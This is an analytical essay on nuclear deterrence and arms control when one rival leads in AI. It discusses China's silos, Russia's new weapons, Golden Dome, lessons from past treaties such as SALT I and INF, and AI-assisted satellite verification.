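The faster AI advances, the further behind a delay in copying leaves a side. If AI research sped up tenfold, as some people expect once AI systems do the research themselves, an eight-month lag would contain as much progress as nearly seven years do now. A wide gap also limits what copying can achieve, because even if the side that is behind steals a model, it still needs chips to run it and factories to build whatever it designs.

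Building up nuclear forces takes years. China began work on its three new silo fields in March 2020, and the Pentagon estimates that it had loaded only about a third of the silos by late 2025. A country that is behind and waits until it can see a threat to its deterrent may therefore have only the fast and dangerous options left, launch on warning and sabotage. That is a reason to start building long before the threat is real, as China and Russia both seem to have done.

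### China's silos

Outside researchers found the silo fields in 2021. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda 2026) describes how a colleague used a Chinese state television clip to locate a training area where inflatable domes, like those used over tennis courts, covered new silos. The domes kept out the desert weather and hid the work from satellites, but they were so distinctive that researchers used them to find three more fields within about a month. Those three fields had room for 320 silos, more than twice as many as Russia has in operation.

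Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, thinks China is building up its nuclear force mainly because it fears that US weapons and missile defences could leave it unable to retaliate. In his account, China has always sized its force for its main adversary. It stopped producing fissile material in the 1980s, once it could hit Soviet cities, though it could barely retaliate against the United States at the time. After 2011 it came to see the United States as its main adversary. It settled the scale of the new force in 2015–16, years before today's AI models existed, so AI cannot have been the original cause.

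Many people in Washington see other motives. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes Trump telling American generals that China would be "equal" in nuclear weapons in five years, and an Air Force general who linked the build-up to a broader effort to reshape the Indo-Pacific. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) also points to politics. Chinese experts had worried about missile defence for decades without getting a large build-up, but then the country's leaders reassessed their priorities as disputes with the West grew. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reports that China's government says it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security".

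The silos fit all of these accounts. A government worried about its arsenal's survival could want them because they force an attacker to use up warheads, and a government that wanted parity or a way to intimidate its neighbours could want them too. The eventual size of China's arsenal would be better evidence. Zhang's account will look stronger if the arsenal levels off while US defences stay small, and the parity account will look stronger if China keeps building anyway.

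That total is very uncertain. Kroenig and Marine use a projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035, which the Pentagon published in 2022 but has left out of its annual reports since. The Pentagon seems to have assumed that recent growth would continue. It now says that production slowed in 2024, though it has not lowered its forecast for 2030. US forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. Even 1,500 would be less than half the current US stockpile.

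China also seems to be preparing to launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues describe a 2021 exercise in which a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation, though it is unclear from the published account whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear. In peacetime China still stores most of its warheads away from its missiles. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 warheads were on missiles in January. To launch on warning, China would have to keep more of them on missiles, at least in a crisis.

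### Russia's new weapons

Russia responded to American technology with weapons designed to get around it. Starchak (2026), in *Russia’s Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse*, traces the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik and the Poseidon torpedo to Russian fears about American missile defence and the growing accuracy of American conventional missiles, which Russia could not afford to match. When the United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Putin warned that Russia would develop nuclear weapons that do not follow a ballistic path. Russian officials came to fear that the United States could strike first with conventional weapons and then intercept whatever Russia fired back.

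Many experts in both the United States and Russia thought US missile defences could not block Russian retaliation, then or in the future, but Putin's government prepared for what the defences might become. Uncertainty about AI could have the same effect, so the side that leads in AI may provoke a build-up with a system that never works.

The two weapons were also cheap for an arms race. Russia needs only a few of them, and Starchak thinks they put no significant pressure on its budget. That weakens the case for arms control as a way to save money. By 2018 Russia had stopped work on two missiles covered by existing treaties, and it moved the resources to weapons that no treaty covered.

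Besides fear for its deterrent, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists prestige, the wish for parity with the United States and the weakness of Russia's conventional forces among Russia's motives. It is unclear how well the new weapons work. Putin announced successful tests of both in October 2025, but according to Grey Dynamics' *Signal and Substance*, they are years from credible service. The share of modern weapons in Russia's nuclear forces fell from 95% to 92% last year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

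Russia has also widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. The conditions in its 2024 policy include attacks on critical infrastructure that would disrupt its nuclear response, which could cover a cyberattack on its command network. Kristensen and colleagues link the change to the war in Ukraine and say it is unclear whether Russia's actual plans have changed. But for a state that fears an AI-assisted cyberattack, broadening its nuclear threat costs much less than building a new command network.

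### Golden Dome

President Trump announced the plan for a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. The Chinese silos and the Russian weapons are older than the plan, so they can only be responses to earlier US defences. Xi and Putin condemned the plan in May. Zhang expects the final size of China's force to depend heavily on what the United States builds.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May that a system of this kind would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years. The administration had budgeted $185 billion, according to DefenseScoop. Most of the difference comes from interceptors in orbit. Buying enough of them to destroy about ten missiles would cost about $730 billion, according to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026). The system would need 7,800 interceptors in space and could engage only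 ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*.

The side that is behind could defeat this part of the system by adding ten missiles and launching them together. Suppose each missile, with its silo and warhead, cost $1 billion, a deliberately generous guess. Ten would cost $10 billion, while the interceptors cost 73 times as much. Even if AI made the interceptors ten times cheaper, as Pimpale expects it could for military hardware in general, they would still cost more than seven times as much as the missiles. China's silo fields are also well suited to a large simultaneous launch. The field at Yumen has 120 silos within about 1,100 square kilometres, so the interceptors in orbit could stop fewer than a tenth of the missiles from that field alone.

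A missile defence that could stop ten missiles would matter much more if better tracking had helped a first strike destroy all but twelve. Beijing and Moscow therefore have some reason to worry about the two together, even if neither would be enough alone.

### Do existing arsenals only buy time?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is the most pessimistic about the state that is behind. During the Cold War, new weapons arrived slowly enough for each superpower to protect its forces before the other's next advance. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike first if it had already had working ICBMs in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. A state that used advanced AI to automate weapons research might make a jump of that size. The other state's arsenal would then only give it time to develop better protection,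 and without comparable AI it could not use that time well enough.

How much time the laggard has depends on how fast each side progresses. Suppose the laggard has 1,550 warheads, 40% of which would survive an attack today. If the leader's progress cuts the survival rate by a fifth each year and the laggard's own efforts then raise it by a tenth, the rate falls by 12% a year, and it takes more than thirty years before fewer than ten warheads would survive. If the leader could halve the survival rate every year while the laggard made no progress, it would take six years. Thirty years is long enough to replace most of a nuclear force, but six may be too short to finish a single class of submarine.

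According to the essay, the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its defences. Russia is more exposed in this analysis because it has almost no ability to compete in AI. Its economy and conventional forces might become obsolete, leaving it with little except nuclear threats. Smaller nuclear powers would be even worse off.

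The essay's assessment of Russia may be too harsh. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, and Russian engineers could use models like it to design decoys or look for flaws in their own command network. They would still need chips and skilled people, but a country can get part of an AI base from abroad, and even by the essay's account, China might supply one.

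Hiding weapons may also stay cheaper than finding them, since the essay concedes that states can buy camouflage and decoys cheaply. China's empty silos could serve as decoys, whether or not China planned it that way. The Pentagon thinks missiles fill more than 100 of the 320 silos, but Korda's team has not been able to confirm this from commercial satellite images. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each silo would need about 200 warheads if it knew which silos were full and 640 if it did not. Kristensen and colleagues add that China can keep launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, and they think no attacker could be sure of destroying them all.

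Cheap hiding is vulnerable, however, because software that learns to recognise one decoy can recognise every copy, and the laggard may not find out that this has happened. The tennis-court domes failed in a similar way, because the covers led researchers to the silos. A laggard would have to keep changing its methods without knowing which ones still worked, though this would probably be less of a burden than matching the leader's AI.

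### When signing helps the laggard

A treaty that capped only warheads could lock in the disadvantage of the side that is behind. That side could benefit a lot from a treaty that also limited whatever was making its forces vulnerable.

The table illustrates the difference using the earlier formula for retaliation. For a leader that has pulled far ahead, it uses the same invented values as before, including defences that let 60% of warheads through.

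| China's choice | Warheads that land in retaliation |
|---|---|
| Accept a cap at 620 warheads, with no limits on US defences | 52 |
| Refuse a cap and build up to 1,000 warheads | 84 |
| Accept a cap at 620 in return for limits that let 90% through US defences | 78 |

In this example, limits on missile defence are worth almost as much to China as another 380 warheads. A cap without those limits would be a bad deal for China, but it might still accept one set near the number of warheads it wants anyway. If the cap were about 1,000, China would give up little if Zhang is right about its motives, but a lot if it is seeking parity. Washington could therefore learn something about which reading is correct from China's response to such an offer.

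Russia has less need to build, but its leaders may not think they are behind. Starchak writes that the Kremlin believes its new weapons have put it ahead, and that it sees negotiations mainly as a way to get concessions on missile defence and precision weapons. He sees no sign that the United States would make those concessions. If the Kremlin is wrong about being ahead, it can miss the period in which it could get the best terms.

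The United States would give up little at present by making one such concession. By the CBO's figures, promising not to build interceptors in orbit would save it about $730 billion, and it would give up the ability to stop about ten missiles. If AI later made interceptors cheap and reliable, the United States would give up much more by making the same promise, and would be less likely to make it. However, Perry World House notes that governments like to keep their options open while they are still adopting a new technology. One compromise would be a cap on missiles that rises if the other side's defences grow. If the United States deployed more than an agreed number of interceptors, China or Russia could add missiles in proportion, so they could sign early without having to accept whatever the United States built next.

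## How earlier treaties fared when one side was ahead

Rivals with unequal technology have signed arms-control treaties before. In four episodes between 1921 and 2002, one side led in an important weapon or in intelligence while the two sides negotiated limits or were bound by them. The treaties lasted from five to about thirty years, and all have ended.

### Reading Japan's cables

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them much wanted to pay for. Naval construction took as much as a third of Japan's national budget. In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building capital ships, the largest warships, for ten years. The United States would scrap 30 ships, Britain 23 and Japan 25, leaving the three fleets in a ratio of 10:10:6.

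The United States could outbuild Japan if Congress provided the money, and it also led in intelligence. The Black Chamber, a codebreaking bureau in New York run by Herbert Yardley, had solved Japan's diplomatic cipher. Over a few months it deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages between the conference delegates and their governments, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*.

Japan's delegates asked for a ratio of 10:7 with the United States. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, follows the talks through the decrypted cables. On 28 November the Black Chamber intercepted instructions from Tokyo that set out how far the delegates could retreat:

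1. They should try for 10:7.
2. If that failed, they could accept 10:6.5.
3. After that, they could accept 10:6, if Japan kept its new battleship *Mutsu* and the other powers agreed to reduce or freeze their Pacific fortifications.
4. They should avoid Hughes's original 10:6 if possible.

Hughes insisted on 10:6, and by mid-December Tokyo had given up on 10:7. The final terms closely matched the third position. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and the three governments agreed not to strengthen their bases on some Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines.

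The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000. At a ratio of 10:7, Japan would have had another 52,500 tons, enough for one and a half battleships of the largest size permitted. If Hughes had not seen the cables and had met Japan halfway, Japan would have gained 26,250 tons, less than one such ship.

Even that may overstate what the codebreakers achieved. Markle finds that Hughes had settled on his plan before the conference and hardly changed it. The US ambassador in Tokyo was also reporting that the Japanese government would not back its delegates if they held out. NSA, the codebreakers' successor, gives them somewhat more credit. Its *The Black Chamber* (2021) calls the decrypts "of mixed importance", since some arrived after newspapers had printed the same news, but concludes that they helped bring Japan down to the lowest terms it would accept.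 Both accounts are consistent with Hughes already intending to hold firm and learning from the decrypts that he could do so safely.

Japan had reasons to accept an unequal ratio. Its chief delegate, Baron Kato, cabled on 1 December that if the talks failed, a naval race would leave Japan with less than 60% of the American fleet. The laggard in the earlier bargaining example makes the same calculation. The United States also agreed not to strengthen its bases in Guam and the Philippines. Japan cared about this more than tonnage, because without strong bases there the US Navy would find it hard to fight near Japan. The United States gave up little, since Congress was not going to pay for the fortifications anyway.

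The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Within two years the signatories were building cruisers up to the maximum size allowed, and by the late 1920s the cruiser race had caused serious friction between Britain and the United States. Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the 60% ratio. In 1931 Yardley, who had lost his job, published a book from which the Japanese public learned how the Americans had read Japan's cables. Japan invaded Manchuria that September, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which it did two years later. The book probably weakened Japanese support for the treaty, but resentment over the ratio predated it.

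A state that leads in AI might learn its rival's negotiating instructions, much as Hughes learned Japan's in 1921. The effect on the talks could be worse than it was then, because Japan did not know how much Hughes could read. A government that suspects the other side can read its messages has reason to give its negotiators very little room to compromise.

### Multiple warheads and SALT I

When the superpowers began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969, each led in a different area. The Soviet Union was deploying about 200 ICBMs a year, while the United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States led in multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to drop several warheads on separate targets. It had them ready for deployment five years before the Soviet Union did, according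 to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*.

An essay in War on the Rocks recounts that Soviet leaders turned down earlier American proposals because a freeze would have locked in American superiority. They agreed to limits only once they had caught up in launchers. This weakens the case for an early treaty, since a country that is behind but expects to catch up may prefer to do that first.

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the five-year Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites, one for its capital and one for a missile field. The two countries later cut the limit to one. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers. The figures below come from *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives.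 The warhead totals are estimates that the White House sent to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to defend the deal.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 |
| All missile launchers | 1,710 | 2,347 |
| Warheads (June 1972 estimate) | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |

Under the SALT I Interim Agreement, the Soviet Union could have 37% more launchers, while the United States had about 59% more warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out that the agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, so either side could add multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told senators that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant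 advantage. He expected the U.S. lead in warheads to last through the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too.

Some American officials had wanted to ban MIRVs while there was still time. Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency and led the delegation, proposed in 1969 that both countries "stop where we are" on offensive and defensive weapons. He warned that leaving a weapon out of a treaty would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

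The timing mattered because a ban on missiles with several warheads was easier to check before testing was complete. Satellites and radar could observe flight tests, so both sides could monitor a test ban from a distance. Once the missiles had been tested enough to deploy, only inspectors could tell them from single-warhead missiles, which looked the same from outside. The United States began testing multiple-warhead missiles in August 1968. By June 1969 it had flown seven tests on Minuteman ICBMs and planned another 21 within a year.

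Nixon forbade Smith to offer the freeze. In 1970 the United States did propose a MIRV ban, but it required on-site inspections. According to Kieninger, the White House included them because it expected Moscow to refuse. The Soviet side responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing. This would have let Soviet engineers catch up, and the United States would have had no good way to verify compliance.

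Kissinger later gave his reasons in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that MIRVs were the only funded programme that could counter the Soviet missile build-up, that he had doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos, and that the Soviets had ignored hints that they could raise the subject. But Kieninger shows that Nixon had not let his own delegation raise it in the opening talks, so the hints cannot have been very strong. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a real offer.

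The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs. At that rate it could have closed the 1972 gap of 2,200 warheads in under five years if the United States had added none. Soviet missiles were also larger than American ones and could each carry more warheads. Smith's agency had warned in 1969 that 400 heavy missiles with eight warheads each would give the Soviet Union 3,200 warheads to aim at the Minuteman force, or about three for every silo.

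MIRVs also made it more attractive to strike first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one. If every missile carries a single warhead, an attacker would need 200 missiles to destroy the other side's 100, but it has only 100. If every missile carries ten, it needs only 20 and has 80 left. The American lead in MIRVs lasted a few years, and the Soviet MIRVs that followed were a problem for much longer. The United States spent much of the next decade worrying about its silos, although submarines kept both countries' deterrents safe.

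The ABM Treaty worked better. Neither country built a nationwide missile defence for the next thirty years. The Soviet Union had wanted this part most, and in December 1970 it formally proposed a deal on missile defences alone, which would have left its missile programme unrestricted, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that Nixon's government sought disarmament, stability and advantage in the same treaty. That may be why it passed in Washington, though the desire for advantage also kept MIRVs out of the deal. The United States had first justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm the interceptors around Moscow, but it continued the MIRV programme even after the treaty capped those interceptors.

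### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

In 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a nationwide missile defence partly based in space. The United States was then well ahead of the Soviet Union in computing and electronics. According to Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, Soviet leaders feared that accurate new American missiles could destroy their ICBMs and that SDI could then stop any missiles they fired back. They therefore wanted limits on both offensive and defensive advanced weapons. China and Russia have the same worry today about Golden Dome and AI-assisted tracking.

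Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed in outline to cut their long-range forces to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each, roughly half of what they had, and they discussed eliminating nuclear weapons altogether. But Gorbachev wanted both sides, for ten years, to stay in the ABM Treaty and keep research on space-based defences inside laboratories. Reagan accepted the ten years but insisted on being free to test the defences outside laboratories.

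Reagan tried to resolve this by offering to share the finished technology. Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, computer-controlled machine tools or milking machines. The meeting ended without an agreement.

Reagan seems to have been sincere when he promised to share missile defence technology with the Soviet Union, but Gorbachev had good reasons to discount the promise. The technology did not exist yet, so a later president would have to hand it over. Sharing a working system would also have shown the Soviets how to defeat it, so the American armed forces and Congress would probably have objected. Soviet engineers could not easily have told whether they were getting the best version.

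A country leading in AI would face all of these doubts if it offered to share its military AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, much as it restricted exports of machine tools in the 1980s. While it withholds chips, a promise to share something far more valuable later is hard to believe. Handing over something useful at signing would be more convincing.

The two governments failed to agree on a package at Reykjavik, but they later settled parts of it separately. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently back from internal exile, had argued that month for dropping the link, because he thought a capable opponent could always defeat such a defence more cheaply than the Americans could build it.

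Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In return for the larger Soviet cuts, the United States gave up its Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory within about ten minutes. The treaty left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the United States was strong.

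The INF Treaty brought in inspections that Moscow had refused for decades. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*).

Gorbachev could separate intermediate-range missiles from SDI because the Soviet Union did not depend on them to retaliate against the United States. Destroying them did not make SDI a greater threat to its ability to retaliate. Cutting long-range missiles did, because each missile given up would make the remaining force easier to intercept. The Soviet Union nevertheless accepted such cuts in the START I treaty of 1991, without new limits on SDI. It declared at the time that it might leave START I if the United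 States abandoned the ABM Treaty.

Cameron reads START I as an American victory. He argues that American negotiators used the language of stability to single out the Soviet weapons that worried them most, mainly heavy ICBMs, and left their own high-technology weapons fairly unrestricted. If he is right, the side that is behind will sometimes sign on the leader's terms. The treaty would also show that a leader can use arms control to extend its lead, which gives Beijing and Moscow a reason not to sign the next one.

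The INF Treaty ended in August 2019. The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China.

### Leaving the ABM Treaty

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty so that it could build defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. The treaty let either party withdraw on six months' notice if that party itself judged that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The National Security Archive had described overturning the treaty as the administration's ultimate aim, while Vladimir Putin still regarded it as a source of stability.

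Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. This was plainly true at the time, because Russia had more than 5,000 long-range warheads, far more than the few dozen interceptors the United States has since deployed could stop. In May 2002 the two presidents even signed a new treaty requiring each country to reduce its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012.

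In a less noticed response, Russia declared on 14 June 2002, the day after the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, that it was no longer bound by START II. That treaty, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with MIRVs, which Russia still deploys. It had never entered into force, partly because Russia's parliament had made it conditional on the ABM Treaty's survival. The superpowers had already missed a chance to ban MIRVs in 1969, and they lost another when the United States left the ABM Treaty.

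Russia's strongest response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty came only in 2018, when Putin presented the Burevestnik cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo as answers to it. An American official who judged the withdrawal in 2003 would have thought that it had done the United States very little harm.

The treaties gave their parties different amounts of warning before a withdrawal took effect.

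| Treaty | Notice required | Who left | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years | Japan | December 1934 | December 1936 |
| ABM Treaty | Six months | United States | December 2001 | June 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Six months | United States | February 2019 | August 2019 |

A short notice period is safe if the state that leaves needs much longer to build what the treaty had banned. The United States placed its first new interceptor in a silo in Alaska in July 2004, about two and a half years after Bush announced withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so Russia had far more than the six months' notice to respond. A laggard might not get that extra time with software, because a leader could develop tracking or missile-defence software while still complying with a treaty and start using it the day the treaty ended. If AI also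 sped up military research tenfold, six months would bring as much progress as five years do now. Negotiators could set a longer notice period, perhaps as long as the laggard would need to disperse or expand its forces, but the leader would want something in return for accepting it.

A longer notice period would not solve the political problem. The presidents who withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties were not the ones who had negotiated them, so a state that is behind has to trust later American presidents as well as the one who signs. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examines the related question of why states sign agreements and then fail to ratify them. It found that strict verification, a way to settle disputes, or having two parties rather than many made no statistically significant difference to ratification. The researchers suspect that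 domestic politics explains most of the failure to ratify, but they base this on individual cases because their data do not measure domestic politics.

### The wider record

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre has built a database of arms-control agreements going back to 1817. The centre released a first version in June 2024 and a larger one a year later, according to its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. The current version has 128 agreements. Several teams analysed it at a two-day research event in April 2026 and published short papers afterwards.

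One of these papers sorts all 128 agreements by how much oversight they have. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, use four levels:

- verified compliance, where somebody has the right to check what states report
- demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks
- consultation, where states can raise concerns but have no binding procedure
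- no oversight at all

Nearly 40% of the agreements, or about fifty, fall into the last group. The agreements date from 1817 to 2021, despite the paper's title. The percentage is a share of agreements, although one of the paper's headings gives it as 40% of all regulated weapons. Each agreement counts once, so the INF Treaty, which eliminated 2,692 missiles, has the same weight as a minor regional pact. The database also includes political agreements that nobody ratified, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The figure therefore shows that governments often sign agreements without any means of checking compliance, but not that 40% of the world's dangerous weapons go unchecked.

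The trend over time is more relevant to a new nuclear treaty. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. They conclude that verification needs mutual trust when both sides feel very vulnerable. They describe the top level as checking by an independent body, which doesn't fit some of their examples well. In SALT I each side relied on its own satellites, and under the INF Treaty and START I the parties inspected each other.

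In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification in 31 of the agreements from 0 to 100, giving the most weight to the number of checks and the depth of access. START I scored highest, at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8 and the INF Treaty at 53.7. The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, scored only 18.8. The team attributes the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strong checks.

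An AI lead is bad for verification if symmetry is necessary, but the symmetry is their interpretation of the cases, and the scores do not measure it. START I is also a strange example of symmetry, because by Cameron's account it favoured the side with better technology, and the Soviet Union was months from collapse when it signed. The symmetry that mattered was probably narrower. Each side had thousands of warheads and the same right to inspect the other's bases, and an American lead in electronics did not change that. A lead in AI might upset this symmetry if it let one side learn much more than the other from the same inspection.

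### Why AI may be a harder test

Four episodes are a very small sample, and three of them involve the same two countries and the same agreement, the ABM Treaty. Most of the four also ended in a deal, and a list of successful treaties leaves out lagging countries that refused a deal and built the weapon themselves. The Soviet Union did this after the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed in 1946 to hand atomic energy over to an international authority and give up its bombs once controls were working.

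The earlier leads were also slow to take effect. The United States led in MIRVs by about five years, and it took most of the 1970s to fit the warheads to its missiles and submarines. CAISI estimates that the US lead over China in AI models is only about eight months. But if AI sped up research enough, a lead that short could matter as much as the earlier leads did, and the side behind would have far less time to notice and respond.

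Earlier leads were mostly in a single kind of weapon. Soviet engineers knew what a MIRV was and roughly how to build one, and the Americans could count Soviet flight tests. A state that is behind in AI may not know whether its rival has become better at finding submarines, breaking into command networks or designing interceptors.

In the three nuclear episodes, the side that was behind could also retaliate throughout. The Soviet Union had more than 2,000 missiles when it signed SALT I, and it never faced a missile defence that worked. Russia had thousands of warheads when Bush left the ABM Treaty, which is why Putin could respond so calmly. China has about 620 warheads today, so its ability to retaliate would be less secure if an American lead in AI began to threaten its missiles.

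## What AI adds to the monitoring of nuclear forces

Software that can find a missile truck in a satellite image can also help count a country's missile trucks. If it worked well enough, two rivals could check compliance with a treaty without sending inspectors to each other's bases. Russia now opposes such inspections. Governments have argued since the 1950s about how far instruments can replace inspectors, and one of those disputes helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests.

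### Three inspections or seven

In July 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether governments could detect violations of a nuclear test ban. Tests in the air and under water would be fairly easy to detect. Underground tests were harder, because earthquakes produce similar seismic waves and the scientists had data from only one contained underground explosion, an American test in 1957. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how widely the proposals varied. The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110 monitoring posts, while two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The delegates settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land, which its author expected to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate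 the unidentified events, which the Soviet side expected to number about 20 a year and the American side about 100.

The governments then bargained over how many inspections to allow. According to Time's chronology, the United States suggested 20 a year in 1960 and had lowered that to seven by February 1963, when the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three. Nikita Khrushchev regarded anything above three as spying, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground, and governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next thirty years.

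The difference between seven inspections and three, which was in dispute, mattered less than the number of unexplained events. If one of 100 unexplained events in a year was a secret test, seven inspections chosen at random would have a 7% chance of reaching it, and three would have a 3% chance. With 20 unexplained events, the chances would be 35% and 15%. If better instruments had cut the number to five, even three inspections would have had a 60% chance. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the capability the United States wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the network the scientists had proposed.

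The numbers had taken on symbolic importance too. The two sides also disagreed over whether to set up three or seven automatic seismic stations, though Wiesner told Kennedy in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that these stations would add little to what the United States could already detect.

The superpowers later managed without inspectors for several years. They signed SALT II, which limited missile launchers and bombers, in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) points out that both countries still observed its limits until 1986. They monitored each other with satellites, intercepted signals and human sources, and avoided hiding their forces in ways that would have made monitoring impossible.

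### Inspections without inspectors

Korda and Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, propose replacing New START with an agreement that relies on cooperative technical means, which is remote monitoring with the active help of the monitored state. Each side would keep to New START's limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, and promise not to interfere with the other's satellites. Each would also show its forces to the other's satellites on request.

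Silos are the easiest to count. An American Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and nearly 8 metres wide, so digging one leaves a pile of roughly 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Countries assemble mobile launchers, submarines and bombers in a few well-known buildings, and analysts can watch for new ones coming out. Analysts can also count submarines in port from satellite images, and a navy would have to give notice and show a submarine to satellites before the submarine left an underground base.

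Mobile launchers are harder to track once they leave the factory. Crews could put a code or simple symbol on each truck while it is in its garrison and remove the mark before going on patrol. The marks would help analysts count the trucks a country chose to show, but could not prove that there were no others.

To check whether a launcher contains a missile, the monitoring state would choose a silo or a submarine in port, and the host would open the hatch during a satellite pass. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres may not be sharp enough. In one such image, the five bumps inside a submarine's open tubes could be loaded missile canisters or watertight seals. Government satellites are about three times sharper, as outside analysts learned in 2019 when Trump tweeted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch. But a cover or an inflatable object could still make a full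 silo look empty. The host could light the inside of its silos, paint the missiles' nose shrouds in distinctive colours or place radar reflectors in empty silos. These measures would help an honest government show that it was complying, but would do less against one that had built a good fake.

Satellites could also detect crews loading missiles. A Sandia National Laboratories report estimated that loading a large Russian SS-18 took about 12 hours, and the work requires cranes and other heavy vehicles. A satellite that passed once a day would see about half of these operations if crews started at random times. But satellite orbits are predictable, so a crew could start just after one pass and finish before the next unless satellites passed at least every 12 hours. The host might also describe loading as maintenance, which would look suspicious only if it happened unusually often.

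AI plays the largest part in monitoring bombers. Morić and Korda show how an algorithm can find aircraft in radar images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base, count them and sort them by type. Radar works through cloud, so the system could keep counting in bad weather. When the sky cleared, it could direct sharper optical satellites to read a code painted on each bomber, and analysts could then check that the bombers were at their declared bases. The demonstration used 2020 images of a single base, which is too little evidence to estimate how often such a system would mistake another large aircraft for a nuclear bomber.

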